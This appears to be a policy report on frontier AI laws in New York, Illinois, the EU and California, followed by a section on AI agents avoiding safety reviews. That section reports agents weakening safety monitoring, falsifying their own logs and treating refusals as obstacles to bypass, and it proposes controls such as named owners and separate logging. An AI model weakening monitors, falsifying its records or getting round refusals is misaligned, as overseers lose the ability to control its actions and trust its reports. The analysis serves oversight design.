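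A large developer will need to file a disclosure statement before it can develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement mainly covers the company's owners, offices and contacts, although the requirement to file first resembles a licence. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day plus any fees owed.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027 (law firm Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The state has opened registration, and its attorney general announced an enforcement unit on November 17 (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Hochul has said the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch" (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The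 act lets the state's new AI oversight office make rules to implement it and consider extra reporting requirements, but it is not obvious that the office could demand a kill switch without a further law.

Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of these developers when its governor signed a law on July 6, 2026. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the annual audits start a year later (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Auditors must be independent, suitably experienced, and able to see all the material they need (DLA Piper, 2026). Two members of Congress have also released a draft federal bill under which the government would license organisations that audit large developers.

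In the European Union, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing its Code of Practice and giving the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets the Code's criteria. METR quotes a rule requiring them to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. Signatories also commit to going ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable. The company therefore decides first and does not need the European Commission's approval to release a model. But the Act lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine developers that do not comply.

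| Law | Status in December 2026 | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers in August 2026 | The developer's own risk decisions, backed by the Commission's power to seek a model's restriction or withdrawal |
| California SB 53 | In force | Published frameworks, incident reports, whistleblower protection and fines |
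| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Published frameworks, incident reports, registration and fines |
| Illinois AI safety law | Takes effect January 1, 2027, with audits from 2028 | Safety and transparency duties, and independent audits |

People disagree about whether disclosure is enough. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) rates the act, SB 53, against ten principles of AI governance and finds that it aligns with them only partially or vaguely. Disclosure can show outsiders that a safety team has no power, but someone still has to press the company to change that.

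### When AI agents avoid a review

AI agents now do much of the engineering work at AI developers, so they, as well as human staff, might get around a safety team. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened its safety monitoring, and METR reported that it had found gaps in what OpenAI monitored.

Building goodwill with engineers will not stop AI agents from bypassing refusals, because an agent has no career to protect and no reason to confide in an adviser. It may treat a refusal as an obstacle to finishing its task. Technical controls matter more, and an agent should not be able to change the system that approves its own releases. Training can also help. In OpenAI's tests, its Astra agent never tried to get around an automatic refusal. But an agent that avoided a control in one task out of 10,000 would still do so 100 times in a million tasks.

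It can also be unclear who is responsible. A manager might tell an agent to launch a feature by Friday and never ask how it got approval. Other agents keep following an instruction long after the person who gave it has changed jobs. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a survey in which 82% of organisations had found agents running that nobody had approved. They treat the figure as rough, and a company that sells control tools commissioned the survey.

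One proposal is to give every agent a named owner, a written purpose, only the permissions it needs, and an expiry date. A separate system should record what each agent does, because agents in OpenAI's tests falsified their own logs. A company could also make the owner responsible for any review the agent skips, so that managers could not avoid the safety team by delegating work to an agent.

Agents also make more work for reviewers. Ten reviewers who each work 40 hours a week can spend four hours on each of 100 features. If agents raise the weekly number of features to 400, the reviewers will have one hour for each. They could use other agents for the first checks, but if those are copies of the same model as the agents that built the features, they may overlook the same dangers.

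Evasion by agents may at least be easier to study than evasion by staff, because a separate system can record nearly everything an agent does, while a manager who decides not to mention a feature may leave no trace. A developer could measure how often a refusal leads agents to bypass a control by comparing what they do after refusals with what they do after approvals.
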